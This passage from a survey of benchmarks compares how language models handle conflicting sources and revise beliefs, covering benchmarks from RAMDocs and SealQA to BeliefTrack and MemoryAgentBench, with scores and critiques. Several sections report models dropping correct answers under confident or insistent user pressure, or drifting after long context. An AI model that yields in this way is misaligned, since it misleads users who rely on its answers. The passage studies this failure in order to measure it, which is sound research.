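Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response had the expected form, and its judgments matched human judgments on 89 of 100 examples. It was also one of the models under test, so its own scores may be somewhat inflated.

With the ordinary prompt, Gemini's response contained the correct answer for 91% of the questions that had one, but only 68% of all its responses had the expected form. For example, one question asks when season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* started. Most pages give April 4, 2017, but one gives May 30. Another page lists May 30 as the date the season ended, so a careful reader can work out where the wrong date came from. A response that gives both dates contains the correct answer but doesn't have the expected form.

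When the prompt named the type of conflict, Gemini's score on disputed questions rose from 36% to 88%. Evidently it could write a neutral summary but often did not recognize that one was needed. When the model had to identify the type itself before answering, it scored 73%. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) proposes a similar procedure, in which the model assesses each document, names the type of conflict and then answers. It also instructs the model not to decline to answer just because the documents disagree.

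CONFLICTS has only five cases of misinformation, too few to show how well models handle false sources. Cattan and colleagues think search engines probably keep most pages with misinformation out of the top ten results. Researchers have had to plant false documents to test models on larger numbers of them.

### Planted errors in RAMDocs

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) combines ambiguous names and false documents in the same questions. In one example, the user asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third falsely gives 1998 for the basketball player. The correct response includes 1963 and 1956 but not 1998.

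Their dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 questions with one to three valid answers each, and one to three documents support each valid answer. Each question also has up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents and up to two false ones, which Wang and colleagues made by replacing the correct answer in a real document. A response is scored as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. The scorer does not check whether the response matches each answer to the right subject, such as 1963 to the right Michael Jordan.

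When given all the documents at once, Llama 3.3 70B answered 32.6% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o mini 25% and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6%. Wang and colleagues also assigned each document to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate, which raised the scores by only two to six points.

In a further test, the model received two documents, each supporting a different valid answer, and one to three more that all supported the same false answer. The ordinary method's score fell by 46% as the number of documents supporting the false answer increased.

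It isn't clear that a perfect reader would do much better. If a false document differs from a true one only in the birth year, a reader who knows nothing about Michael Jordan can't tell which is right unless the false year clashes with the rest of the text (a man born in 1998 can't have won a championship in 1991). In that case, the model only has to spot a badly edited document. Otherwise, it has to rely on memory. RAMDocs doesn't include information about how a source got its date, so the model can't compare the sources' reliability as it could with a monitoring log and a message.

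### Finding and sorting contradictions

In *MAGIC*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) test whether a model notices a contradiction, not whether it can resolve it. They took groups of linked facts from Wikidata, had a language model alter them to create one to four contradictions, and turned both versions into text. People filtered out trivial and incoherent results. The benchmark has 1,080 pairs of passages, and in 588 of them the reader has to combine several facts to see the contradiction. For example, one passage says that the Brazilian state of Tocantins contains the town of Novo Jardim, while the other says that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso and that Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. To see the conflict, the reader has to know that a town belongs to only one state.

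| Model | Noticed a conflict | Located every conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 38% |
| o1 | 68% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 43% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38% | 17% |

The scores for locating conflicts are more informative than the scores for noticing them, because every pair contains at least one conflict and a model that always reported one would score 100% for noticing. Some of the missed conflicts are also debatable. Lee and colleagues fault OpenAI's o1 for often reporting no conflict in ambiguous cases, such as when one passage says "A consists of B" and the other says "A has C" and "B is not part of C". But all three statements can be true if B and C are separate parts of A.

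Unlike MAGIC, which uses artificial passages, ConfRAG uses real web pages that Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected for *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*. It has 1,814 questions, with an average of 9.6 pages each and about 2,000 words on a typical page. GPT-4o extracted each page's answer and reasons and grouped pages that agreed, and annotators checked the groups. For 57% of the questions, the groups contradict each other. This is much higher than the 25% Liu and colleagues found, because Yuan and colleagues looked for controversial questions.

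One question is whether people with a cold should avoid dairy products. One page says yes because milk can increase mucus. Two others say no, including a study of volunteers infected with a cold virus. The model has to sort the pages into these groups and state each group's answer and reasons. It receives a score from 0 to 1 for each part.

| | Grouping pages | Covering the answers | Covering the reasons |
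|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| People | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The low human scores suggest that the scorer is part of the problem. It checks for keywords, so it can miss a correct answer that uses different words. Models also lost points for formatting mistakes, such as listing a page in two groups.

ConfRAG doesn't test whether a model can judge which answer is right, because it gives the study of volunteers no more weight than a page that merely repeats a belief about milk. Yuan and colleagues also removed pages that supported several conflicting answers. This separated the groups more cleanly, but it may have removed the pages that weigh both sides, which would often be the most useful in a real dispute.

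### Search agents and misleading results

All these benchmarks supply the documents. A search agent has to find its own, and a bad query can return only pages that support the wrong side of a dispute. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen et al., 2025) contains questions for which a Google search returns conflicting or useless pages. Each question has one correct answer, supported by web pages. Unlike many of GAIA's questions, they aren't meant to be easy to answer from an obvious source.

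The main set, Seal-0, contains 111 questions that several models, including GPT-4.1, failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts. The larger Seal-Hard set has 254 questions, including those in Seal-0.

| Model | Seal-0, with search | Seal-Hard, without search | Seal-Hard, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.8% | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| o3 | 14.4% | not tested | 32.7% |
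| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 37.8% | 63.8% |

GPT-4.1's score of zero isn't very informative, since the researchers chose questions that it failed. DeepSeek-R1 couldn't search by itself, so they pasted Google results into its prompt, and its accuracy fell by half. The results helped it slightly on recent events but hurt it on facts that never change, where its memory had been more reliable than the pages. GPT-5 came out after the benchmark, so its training data may include the questions. Developers have since released stronger models.

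People found the questions hard too. On 50 questions from Seal-Hard, five researchers with free use of Google averaged 39%. When they received five pages per question, one correct and four misleading, they averaged 50%. The best of them reached 72%.

SealQA's scores depend on more than the ability to handle conflicts. When Pham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only pages with the correct answer, it got just 48% right, so much of the difficulty is in understanding the question or the page. Models also did slightly better when search results conflicted than when none contained the answer (35% versus 30% for o3).

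The researchers also suggest that longer reasoning may make a model more susceptible to misleading pages. On Seal-0, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% as they raised its reasoning effort. But the drop from 17.1% to 14.4% amounts to three of the 111 questions, which is too few to support that explanation.

### Judging how an agent used its sources

Like GAIA, SealQA scores only the final answer. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, describe four agents that all correctly answer "1945" and so get full marks under ordinary scoring. The first cites two independent sources, the second cites three pages that all go back to the same source, the third ignores a page that contradicts its answer, and the fourth cites such a page as support.

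Zhao and colleagues have a language model judge the question, the retrieved pages, the answer and its citations together. The judge checks six layers in order and stops at the first failure.

| Layer | To pass, the answer must |
|---|---|
| 1. Citation | Cite an existing, relevant page for its main claim |
| 2. Several sources | Have at least two cited sources that support the claim |
| 3. Independence | Have support from at least two separate origins |
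| 4. Conflict | Acknowledge any real contradiction among the pages |
| 5. Use of evidence | Keep to what the sources support or, if they conflict, say which source takes which position |
| 6. Adjudication (only if sources conflict) | Weigh authority, date and consistency, or explain why it can't decide |

The label is the number of the failed layer, or 7 if the answer passes them all. Zhao and colleagues applied the layers to 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, that had already passed a correctness check. A third failed because their citations went back to a single origin. Thirty-two overlooked a conflict. Only 85 passed every layer, and the sources conflicted in just five of those.

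Real answers rarely reached the last layers, so the researchers built CSEG-Bench, which tests whether judges assign the right label to each of 1,160 cases. They made the cases by rewriting answers and, where necessary, adding documents to real search results.

| Judge | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% to 60%, depending on reasoning effort |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum effort | 76% |
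| Qwen3-4B after training for this task | 84% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87% |

These figures partly measure agreement with other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro first confirmed that each case had its intended label, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then worked through the layers too. Human experts discarded cases where they disagreed with the models. The remaining cases are therefore fairly clear, so judges may do worse on real answers.

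Such a judge is meant to serve as a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training. Zhao and colleagues used the trained Qwen3-4B to train a larger model that wrote answers from fixed search results. The average label given by an independent judge rose from 2.8 to 4.2. The researchers don't claim that the answers became more accurate, because the method measures only whether an answer fits the retrieved pages.

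### Who decides which source is right

A benchmark that tests whether a model can decide which conflicting source is right needs its own way to establish the correct answer. SealQA relies on the researcher who wrote the question, CONFLICTS on annotators who read the search results, and RAMDocs on its designers' knowledge of which documents they altered. ConflictQA, MAGIC and ConfRAG do not need one because they do not score which side is right.

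In CSEG-Bench, the judge's instructions for the sixth layer give a general ranking of sources: official regulatory documents, independent research institutions, credible media, company communications and, last, personal blogs. They also favour newer information where facts change quickly. An agent that can't decide passes if it names the missing evidence and doesn't claim to be certain, which few other benchmarks reward.

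The ranking is a sensible starting point, but it can favor the wrong source. Suppose an official notice says an outage lasted four minutes, and two customers who timed it independently both say 47. If the notice is right 90% of the time and each customer 80%, the odds for four minutes are 9 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 9 to 16. An agent that follows the ranking would choose the official figure, which has only a 36% chance of being right. The ranking also doesn't settle what to do when authority and date favor different sources, such as a five-year-old official report and a newspaper article from last week.

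Each document in CSEG-Bench comes with an authority level and a date, so an agent could learn to choose the highest level by habit, cite it as the reason and often pass the sixth layer. Zhao and colleagues removed other shortcuts. In early versions, about 81% of the answers that failed this layer used emphatic language, which a judge could have learned to spot, so the researchers rewrote those answers in a neutral tone. But they could not remove the preference for official and recent sources in the same way, because it is part of the definition of a correct answer.

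To distinguish judgment from habit, a benchmark could pair a case where the official source is right with one where another document shows that the official source relied on a faulty clock. SealQA may already penalize some habits, because the questions in its Seal-0 set were revised until several models failed, so any simple rules those models followed didn't work on them.

### The six checks applied

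| Benchmark | Disagreement | Judgment | Arrival | Stability | Dependence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictQA | Yes | No side counts as right | Only across separate runs | No | Measured directly | No |
| CONFLICTS | In most questions | Yes | No | No | Mixed | No |
| RAMDocs | Yes | Partly | No | No | Mostly | No |
| MAGIC | Yes | No | No | No | Mostly | No |
| ConfRAG | In 57% of questions | No | No | No | Mostly | No |
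| SealQA | In many questions | Yes | No | No | Mixed | No |
| CSEG-Bench | In many cases | Partly, by a stated ranking | No | No | Strong | Yes |

These benchmarks meet the disagreement condition far better than the agent and question-answering benchmarks. CONFLICTS and SealQA also require judgment, though CONFLICTS scores the form of the response as much as the choice between sources. CSEG-Bench is the only one that checks whether sources are independent.

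None of these benchmarks tests revision, because the model receives all the evidence before it gives its answer. ConflictQA comes closest, since it records the model's answer before presenting the evidence against it. But the model gets that evidence in a new run, without its earlier answer, as in Zhang and Li's experiment. A SealQA agent may reach one answer after a search and drop it after the next, but the benchmark records only the final answer.

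SealQA could add staged updates without new questions, because it records when each answer last changed. A test could show an agent only the older pages, take its answer and then release the newer ones. The agent should revise its answer if the fact has changed. For the 31% of Seal-Hard questions whose answers never change, the agent should keep a correct answer however many new pages arrive.

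## BeliefTrack and other tests of revision with a computable answer

To release SealQA's web pages to an agent in stages, someone would have to establish the right answer at every stage. In a small artificial world, a program can compute it. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark that uses such a world. The model has a fixed list of hypotheses and receives evidence over several turns. After each turn, it names every hypothesis that the evidence so far allows, and a program compares its list with the correct one.

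BeliefTrack has two environments. In Rule Discovery, a hidden rule sorts triples of numbers into YES and NO, and the hypotheses are possible rules. In Circuit Diagnosis, a circuit has exactly one fault, such as a dead battery or a burnt-out resistor, and the evidence is current and voltage readings.

### A rule that comes back

Take four of the benchmark's rules: the numbers ascend, their product is positive, their sum is greater than 10, or the largest and smallest differ by at most 5. A rule drops out if it predicts a different label from the one on record. A short run, made up for illustration, might go like this:

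| Turn | Evidence | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 4, 8): YES | Ascending, positive product, sum over 10 |
| 2 | (9, 2, 5): NO | Ascending |
| 3 | (6, 3, 1): NO | Ascending |
| 4 | Correction of turn 2: (9, 2, 5) is YES | Sum over 10 |

The fourth rule is eliminated immediately because 8 and 1 differ by 7. In turn 2, the product is 90 and the sum is 16, so the product and sum rules wrongly predict YES and are eliminated too. Turn 3 changes nothing. The correction then rules out ascending order and removes the only evidence against the sum rule, which becomes possible again. The product rule remains eliminated because it wrongly predicts YES for (6, 3, 1).

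The model has to go back to the individual records to get this right. If it had kept only "ascending" after turn 3, it couldn't restore the sum rule, and if it restored everything turn 2 had eliminated, it would wrongly include the product rule. Almeida and Casals mention a related criticism of AGM theory, which has no way to mark where a belief in the set came from.

### Three failures and a strict score

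Xu and colleagues write *S*\*ₜ for the correct set of hypotheses at turn *t* and *Ŝ*ₜ for the model's set. They define three failures:

- *Failed stay*: the correct set is the same as on the turn before, but the model's set is wrong (*S*\*ₜ = *S*\*ₜ₋₁ and *Ŝ*ₜ ≠ *S*\*ₜ). In the example, this would be any answer other than "ascending" at turn 3.
- *Failed update*: a correction changes the correct set, but the model doesn't arrive at the new one (*S*\*ₜ ≠ *S*\*ₜ₋₁ and *Ŝ*ₜ ≠ *S*\*ₜ).
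- *Failed isolation*: the model gives the correct set when it sees only the evidence, but a wrong one when irrelevant comments accompany the same evidence.

The comments praise the model for favouring a wrong hypothesis, assert that hypothesis with great confidence, or press for a quick decision. The confident assertions hurt the model's performance most.

The model attempts each item three times and fails it if any attempt shows the failure. This is the reverse of Pass@3, where one success is enough. If attempts fail independently 20% of the time, the model fails 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the items. A reported failure rate of 47% could therefore mean that from 16% to 47% of single attempts went wrong, depending on how many of the three attempts went wrong on each failed item.

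Failed isolation has a built-in control, since the model must first succeed without the comments, but the other two measures have none. A model counts as failing to "stay" even if it misapplied a rule on the first turn and never had the correct set. In one published transcript from Circuit Diagnosis, the model should have restored a fault in the fourth resistor after a correction, but didn't because it misread the table of readings that each fault produces. BeliefTrack counts this as a failed update, even though attachment to an old belief didn't cause it.

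### Prompting and training

In a pilot, Xu and colleagues gave three large models 135 Rule Discovery items with irrelevant comments. Qwen3.5-Plus made errors on 46.7% of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 31.9% and GPT-5.2 on 20.0%. The pilot reports no comparable error rates without the comments, so the comments may not have caused all of these errors. All three models now have stronger successors.

The main experiments used two much smaller models. The table gives failure rates in percent, so lower is better.

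| Model and method | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unchanged | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| … with a special prompt | 79.0 | 80.0 | 95.0 | 48.0 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| … trained on rules | 0.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 28.3 | 35.0 |
| … trained on circuits | 42.0 | 74.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
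| Qwen3.5-9B, unchanged | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| … with a special prompt | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| … trained on rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| … trained on circuits | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

The special prompt describes the correct procedure: keep a list of valid evidence, ignore opinions, recheck every hypothesis each turn, and restore those that a correction has cleared. It helped the older model somewhat, but four of the six failure rates went up for Qwen3.5-9B. Both models also did worse when more redundant turns followed the decisive evidence, or when a correction came long after the record it replaced.

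Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training favours those that earn more reward, worked far better. The reward for each answer was the overlap between the model's set and the correct one:

reward = |*Ŝ* ∩ *S*\*| / |*Ŝ* ∪ *S*\*|

At turn 4 of the example, "sum over 10" scores 1, "positive product, sum over 10" scores 1/2, and "ascending" scores 0. Failure rates fell by 70.9% on average across both models, both kinds of training and all six measures. Scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge hardly changed.

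### What carried over between the environments

By the table's figures, the 70.9% combines a drop in failures of about 86% in the environment a model had trained on and 55% in the other one. Training on rules reduced failures on circuits by 69%, while training on circuits reduced failures on rules by 42%.

These gains aren't a matter of memorizing answers. Even within one environment, the rules or faults in the test never appeared in training. The training items also contained no irrelevant comments, and isolation failures still fell by 41% to 83%. (For Qwen3.5-9B, the isolation tests had only 43 items in each environment.)

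However, both environments list all the hypotheses, treat every current record as true, mark corrections explicitly and require the same answer format. The models evidently learned a process of elimination that works on a new subject. Nobody tested whether this process helps when the hypotheses aren't listed or a correction might be mistaken. The training might even hurt when a correction is mistaken, because it always rewarded accepting the correction. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much may stop responding to legitimate feedback.

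They also measured the average difference in the models' internal activity before and after training, then added it to the untrained model as it ran. This reduced failures by 49% to 92% on rules but only 13% to 24% on circuits. The circuit results are the fairer test, because they had chosen the settings using the same rule items they evaluated on.

Other experiments give a mixed picture of how models handle corrections. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) uses a text that puts a meeting on Thursday and then corrects this to Monday. In eight of nine models, the odds of predicting the old day over the new one were about 1.8 to 10 times as high as after a control text that mentioned Thursday for a different event. The old value kept some influence, though not necessarily enough to change the answer. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), by contrast, a Qwen model withdrew all 33 of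 its unsupported claims when it received evidence against them. It withdrew none after supporting evidence or after an equally long reply without information. The evidence in both cases bore directly on each claim, so the model didn't have to recompute a chain of eliminations.

Failed isolation also occurs outside artificial worlds. According to *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss when a user insisted on a wrong answer, even though both models had complete evidence for the right one.

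### Withdrawing a conclusion in Belief-R

New information can undercut a conclusion without contradicting anything the model was told. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built a dataset called Belief-R for such cases. One item starts with two premises: if she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and she has an essay to finish. The model should conclude that she will study late. It then gets both premises again with a third:

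| Third premise | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| If the library stays open, she will study late in the library | She may or may not study late |
| If she has textbooks to read, she will study late in the library | She will study late |

The model should withdraw its conclusion in the library case, because the library being open is a further requirement, but keep it in the textbook case, because the textbooks are only another reason to study. Belief-R has 1,074 items that call for withdrawal and 670 that don't. The main score is the average of the model's accuracy on each group.

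Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, and the best scored about 50%. A model that never withdrew a conclusion would also score 50%, with 0% on the problems where it should withdraw the conclusion and 100% on those where it should keep it. Models that did better on one group of problems generally did worse on the other, and asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped.

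Belief-R's answer key follows an experiment on human reasoning and isn't computed by a program. In strict logic, the first two premises still imply that she will study late, whatever the third adds, and the question asks what "necessarily" follows. A model that keeps this conclusion is marked wrong even though its answer is logically valid. Five annotators judged how each third premise relates to the others, and Wilie and colleagues kept only the items on which at least four agreed, about 65% of the original set. A low score may therefore show that a model reads "if" more literally than people do.

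*DeltaLogic* avoids this problem by editing the premises of existing logic puzzles, so that logic alone determines whether the answer changes. In a small trial, Qwen3-1.7B answered 67% of the original questions correctly but only 47% after the edits. When the correct answer changed, it kept its old answer 60% of the time. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona) likewise adds and retracts premises over several turns.

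### Testing the postulates in AGM-Bench

*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, has 2,400 artificial scenarios. A model passes if its beliefs after a revision satisfy the postulates of AGM theory, such as Success, Consistency, Inclusion and Vacuity. A further requirement, Preservation, is that unrelated beliefs stay unchanged.

The seven models tested, among them o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they often violated Inclusion and Preservation, so they changed more than the new information required. After several revisions in a row, they kept beliefs they should have given up and dropped beliefs that the evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models did better on a single revision but got worse faster over a series. The published summary gives no rates for these patterns, so the results can't be compared with BeliefTrack's rates.

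Almeida and Casals explain that the original AGM postulates barely constrain how an agent should handle a series of revisions. AGM-Bench therefore adds postulates that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed for this purpose. Under one of them, if a second input contradicts the first, the agent should end up believing exactly what it would have believed without the first. If an agent reads 47 minutes in the log and then four minutes from the manager, this postulate gives the same result as the last-write rule. A model that kept trusting the log, even for good reasons, would violate the postulate.

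### Distance from the right probability in BayesBench

The logical tests treat a hypothesis as either possible or ruled out. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model's probabilities with those that Bayesian updating would give. The paper tests seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

The simplest of the four environments is a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at first, then after *t* flips with *h* heads, the probability that the next flip lands heads is

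(1 + *h*) / (2 + *t*)

After seven heads in ten flips, this gives 8/12, or 67%. Samanta and colleagues showed the models 100 flips, one at a time, and measured the probability each model gave to answering "heads" when asked to predict the next flip. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while large ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

Part of this overshooting may come from asking the model to predict the next flip. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 75% of the time will be right most often by always predicting heads. A model that does the same gives heads a probability of 100% and appears to have over-updated. Asking for the coin's bias directly would show whether the model had over-updated or was just predicting the likelier outcome.

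Grouping the flips into messages differently also changed the error, though the grouping carries no information. For Qwen 3B, the average error was 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten per message and 18.2 with all 100 in one message.

In the second environment, a model reads 50 ratings from a user of one of four types, with film titles replaced by codes. It has to estimate the user's type and predict a rating for another film. The score is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones:

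distance = ½ Σ |*p*(model) − *p*(Bayes)|

It is 0 if they match exactly and 100% if they have nothing in common.

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| Llama 8B | 61.9% | 39.7% |
| Llama 70B | 45.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3% | 65.7% |

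The largest models came closest to the right probabilities for the user's type but were further off on the rating than the smallest models. Some difference from the Bayesian answers is unavoidable because the models saw only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions.

Whether models update too much or too little seems to depend on the task. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that every model tested overreacted to new data. In repeated games, according to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. The order of the evidence can also change a model's conclusion, which would not happen with a Bayesian reasoner. In the simulated trials in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation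 of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), presenting weak evidence after strong evidence sharply reduced convictions, even when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating.

Such deviations don't necessarily lead to bad choices. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore also compares an agent that chooses its experiments using its own beliefs with a Bayesian agent that chooses its own experiments.

### Beliefs that shift as text accumulates

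All these tests present evidence and check whether a model responds correctly. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked instead for belief changes that nothing in particular justifies. They asked a model a question, had it hold a discussion or read at length, and then asked again.

After ten rounds of debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions, and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2% of survey questions on issues such as gun control. The models' tool choices in related tasks also shifted, though not always by the same amount.

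A change of position after a debate may be a reasonable response to a good argument, and these questions have no answer key to check it against. The reading experiment is better evidence of change without good reason. Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to a survey topic. With conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its position in 83% to 90% of cases in this smaller experiment, so it apparently responded more to the general tone than to arguments about the topic. But they identified related sentences by similarity of meaning, and may have missed relevant arguments that were worded differently.

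### The price of an exact answer

Without a correct answer for each turn, it is hard to tell whether a model keeps its answer because the evidence supports it or because it fails to revise. In *AbductionBench* (2026), models read 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and had to name the actor responsible. They named the same actor throughout in 78.5% of 400 runs, and only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right last one. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy rose from 40% to 44%. The models clearly gained little from the later evidence, but a wrong answer may still have been the best guess at the time, and BeliefTrack's program would show whether it was.

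BeliefTrack gets this precision by deciding in advance what counts as evidence and which record to accept. Its instructions say that a corrected record replaces the old one and that no record may be revised without an explicit correction, so the model never has to assess whether a correction is right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark "does not introduce direct information conflicts". The isolation tests also define confident comments as noise, although a confident remark from an expert at work may be good evidence.

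Exact scoring doesn't require this. In the run with the four rules, suppose the original record for (9, 2, 5) is 90% reliable, the correction comes from a separate source that is 70% reliable, and the other records are certain. Only the ascending rule and the sum rule fit the other records. If both were equally likely at the start, the ascending rule is now 79% likely, by the same calculation as for the log and the manager. BeliefTrack's key gives the sum rule, but the ascending rule is the better answer here, and a program can compute it just as easily.

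If the designers stated how reliable each source was, the model would only have to calculate. They could instead show how often each source had been right before and leave the model to estimate each source's reliability. A program could still compute the best answer.

The medical environment built by Samanta and colleagues comes closest to testing such judgments. A simulated patient describes symptoms accurately, exaggerates them, plays them down or insists on a self-diagnosis, and the model has to judge how urgent the case is. The strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 80%, but models didn't reliably use this to correct their urgency estimates. Stating the suspected style in the question helped several models. Because the patients speak in ordinary language, this environment has no exact Bayesian answer, so the designers used urgency labels from an existing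 dataset.

### The six checks applied

| Check | BeliefTrack | Belief-R | AGM-Bench | BayesBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Between a record and its correction | No | Yes | In the medical cases |
| Judgment | No, the correction always wins | About meaning, not sources | No, new information always wins | In the medical cases |
| Arrival | Yes | Across separate questions | Yes | Yes |
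| Stability | Yes, scored separately | Yes, scored separately | Yes | Not separately |
| Dependence | Strong | Mixed | Mostly | Strong for coins and coded films |
| Independence | No | No | No | No |

BeliefTrack scores stability, which most of the earlier benchmarks omit. It reports failures to keep an answer separately from failures to update one, so a model can't do well by always keeping its answer or always changing it. Belief-R averages scores from two groups for the same purpose, but a model that never revises its answer still gets half the points.

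None of these tests requires a model to notice that two reports have the same origin. In BeliefTrack, repeating a record can't eliminate any more hypotheses, so copies don't change the correct answer. In BayesBench's coin task, the flips are independent. A version in which some messages repeated an earlier flip would show whether a model counts the same flip twice, and the correct probability would still be easy to compute.

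## MemoryAgentBench and the rule that the newest fact wins

In BeliefTrack, a corrected record always replaces the old one. MemoryAgentBench, a widely used test of agents' memory, applies a similar rule to lists of up to 18,000 facts. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) introduced it in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. The benchmark feeds an agent a long text in pieces, tells it to memorize them and asks questions at the end. One of the four abilities it tests is "selective forgetting", which means setting aside information that later information contradicts. Hu and colleagues built the FactConsolidation dataset to test this ability and first released it under the heading "Conflict Resolution".

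### Five facts and two questions

FactConsolidation consists of numbered lists of short statements. Hu and colleagues took pairs of statements from MQuAKE, an older dataset for testing edits to a model's knowledge. One statement in each pair is true, the other contradicts it, and the altered one gets the higher number. A miniature list might look like this (the third and fifth statements come from a real list, and the others are made up):

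1. Ana Ruiz is associated with the sport of tennis.
2. Tennis was created in the country of England.
3. The capital of India is New Delhi.
4. Tennis was created in the country of India.
5. The capital of India is Grosseto.

For the single-hop question "Where was tennis created?", the agent should answer "India" because fact 4 is newer than fact 2. For the multi-hop question "What is the capital of the country where Ana Ruiz's sport was created?", it should go from tennis (fact 1) to India (fact 4) and answer "Grosseto" (fact 5), even though Grosseto is really a town in Italy.

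*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reprints the prompt, which states that newer facts have larger serial numbers and tells the agent to resolve conflicts by finding the newest, so the agent doesn't have to work out which fact to accept. The prompt also tells the agent to ignore real-world facts, and its sample answer names Donald Trump as president of Russia.

The four lists range from 455 statements (about 6,000 tokens) to 18,332 (262,000 tokens). Each comes with 100 single-hop and 100 multi-hop questions, for a total of 800. On the longest list, GPT-4o correctly answered 60% of the single-hop questions and 5% of the multi-hop ones. GPT-5 mini did best, with 78% and 28%, while the memory system Mem0 reached 18% and 2%. Hu and colleagues concluded that selective forgetting remains a serious challenge for every kind of memory they tested.

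### A program that only follows the rule

*Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tests how well the last-write rule performs without a language model. The program that applies the rule is a trivial-rule baseline, a simple procedure that lacks the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure. The one-paragraph model tried on HotpotQA is another example.

The program matches 35 sentence patterns, such as "The capital of X is Y". For each subject and relation, it keeps only the statement with the highest number. To answer a question, it looks for a name it recognizes and follows at most six links from there, using fixed clue words to choose the path. Pakhomov and Nijkamp developed the program on the shortest list and froze it before running it on the other three.

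| List length in tokens | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (used for development) | 100% | 95% |
| 32,000 | 95% | 62% |
| 64,000 | 93% | 73% |
| 262,000 | 88% | 36% |
| All lists | 94.0% | 66.5% |

The program answered 642 of the 800 questions correctly (80.25%). On the three lists that were not used to develop it, it answered 74.5% correctly. It scored higher on the longest list than every system in the published results, but the comparison is loose because the program reads the whole list at once, while the agents receive it in pieces.

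The questions test whether a system replaces old facts. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp made the program keep the first statement instead of the last, it lost 526 of its 642 correct answers. But those questions required only taking the newest statement.

### Answer keys that the newest facts can't produce

The program failed on 158 questions. In 13 of them, it needed a sentence that fitted none of its patterns. In 78, the newest facts led to the answer in the answer key, but the program took a wrong path or stopped before reaching it. In the remaining 67, no path through the newest facts led to the answer in the key.

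One of these 67 questions asks for the capital of the country where the sport of Rogério Ceni, a football goalkeeper, originated. According to the list, that country is India, and the list contains both statements about India's capital from the small example above. The correct answer under the prompt's rule is Grosseto, but the answer key gives New Delhi.

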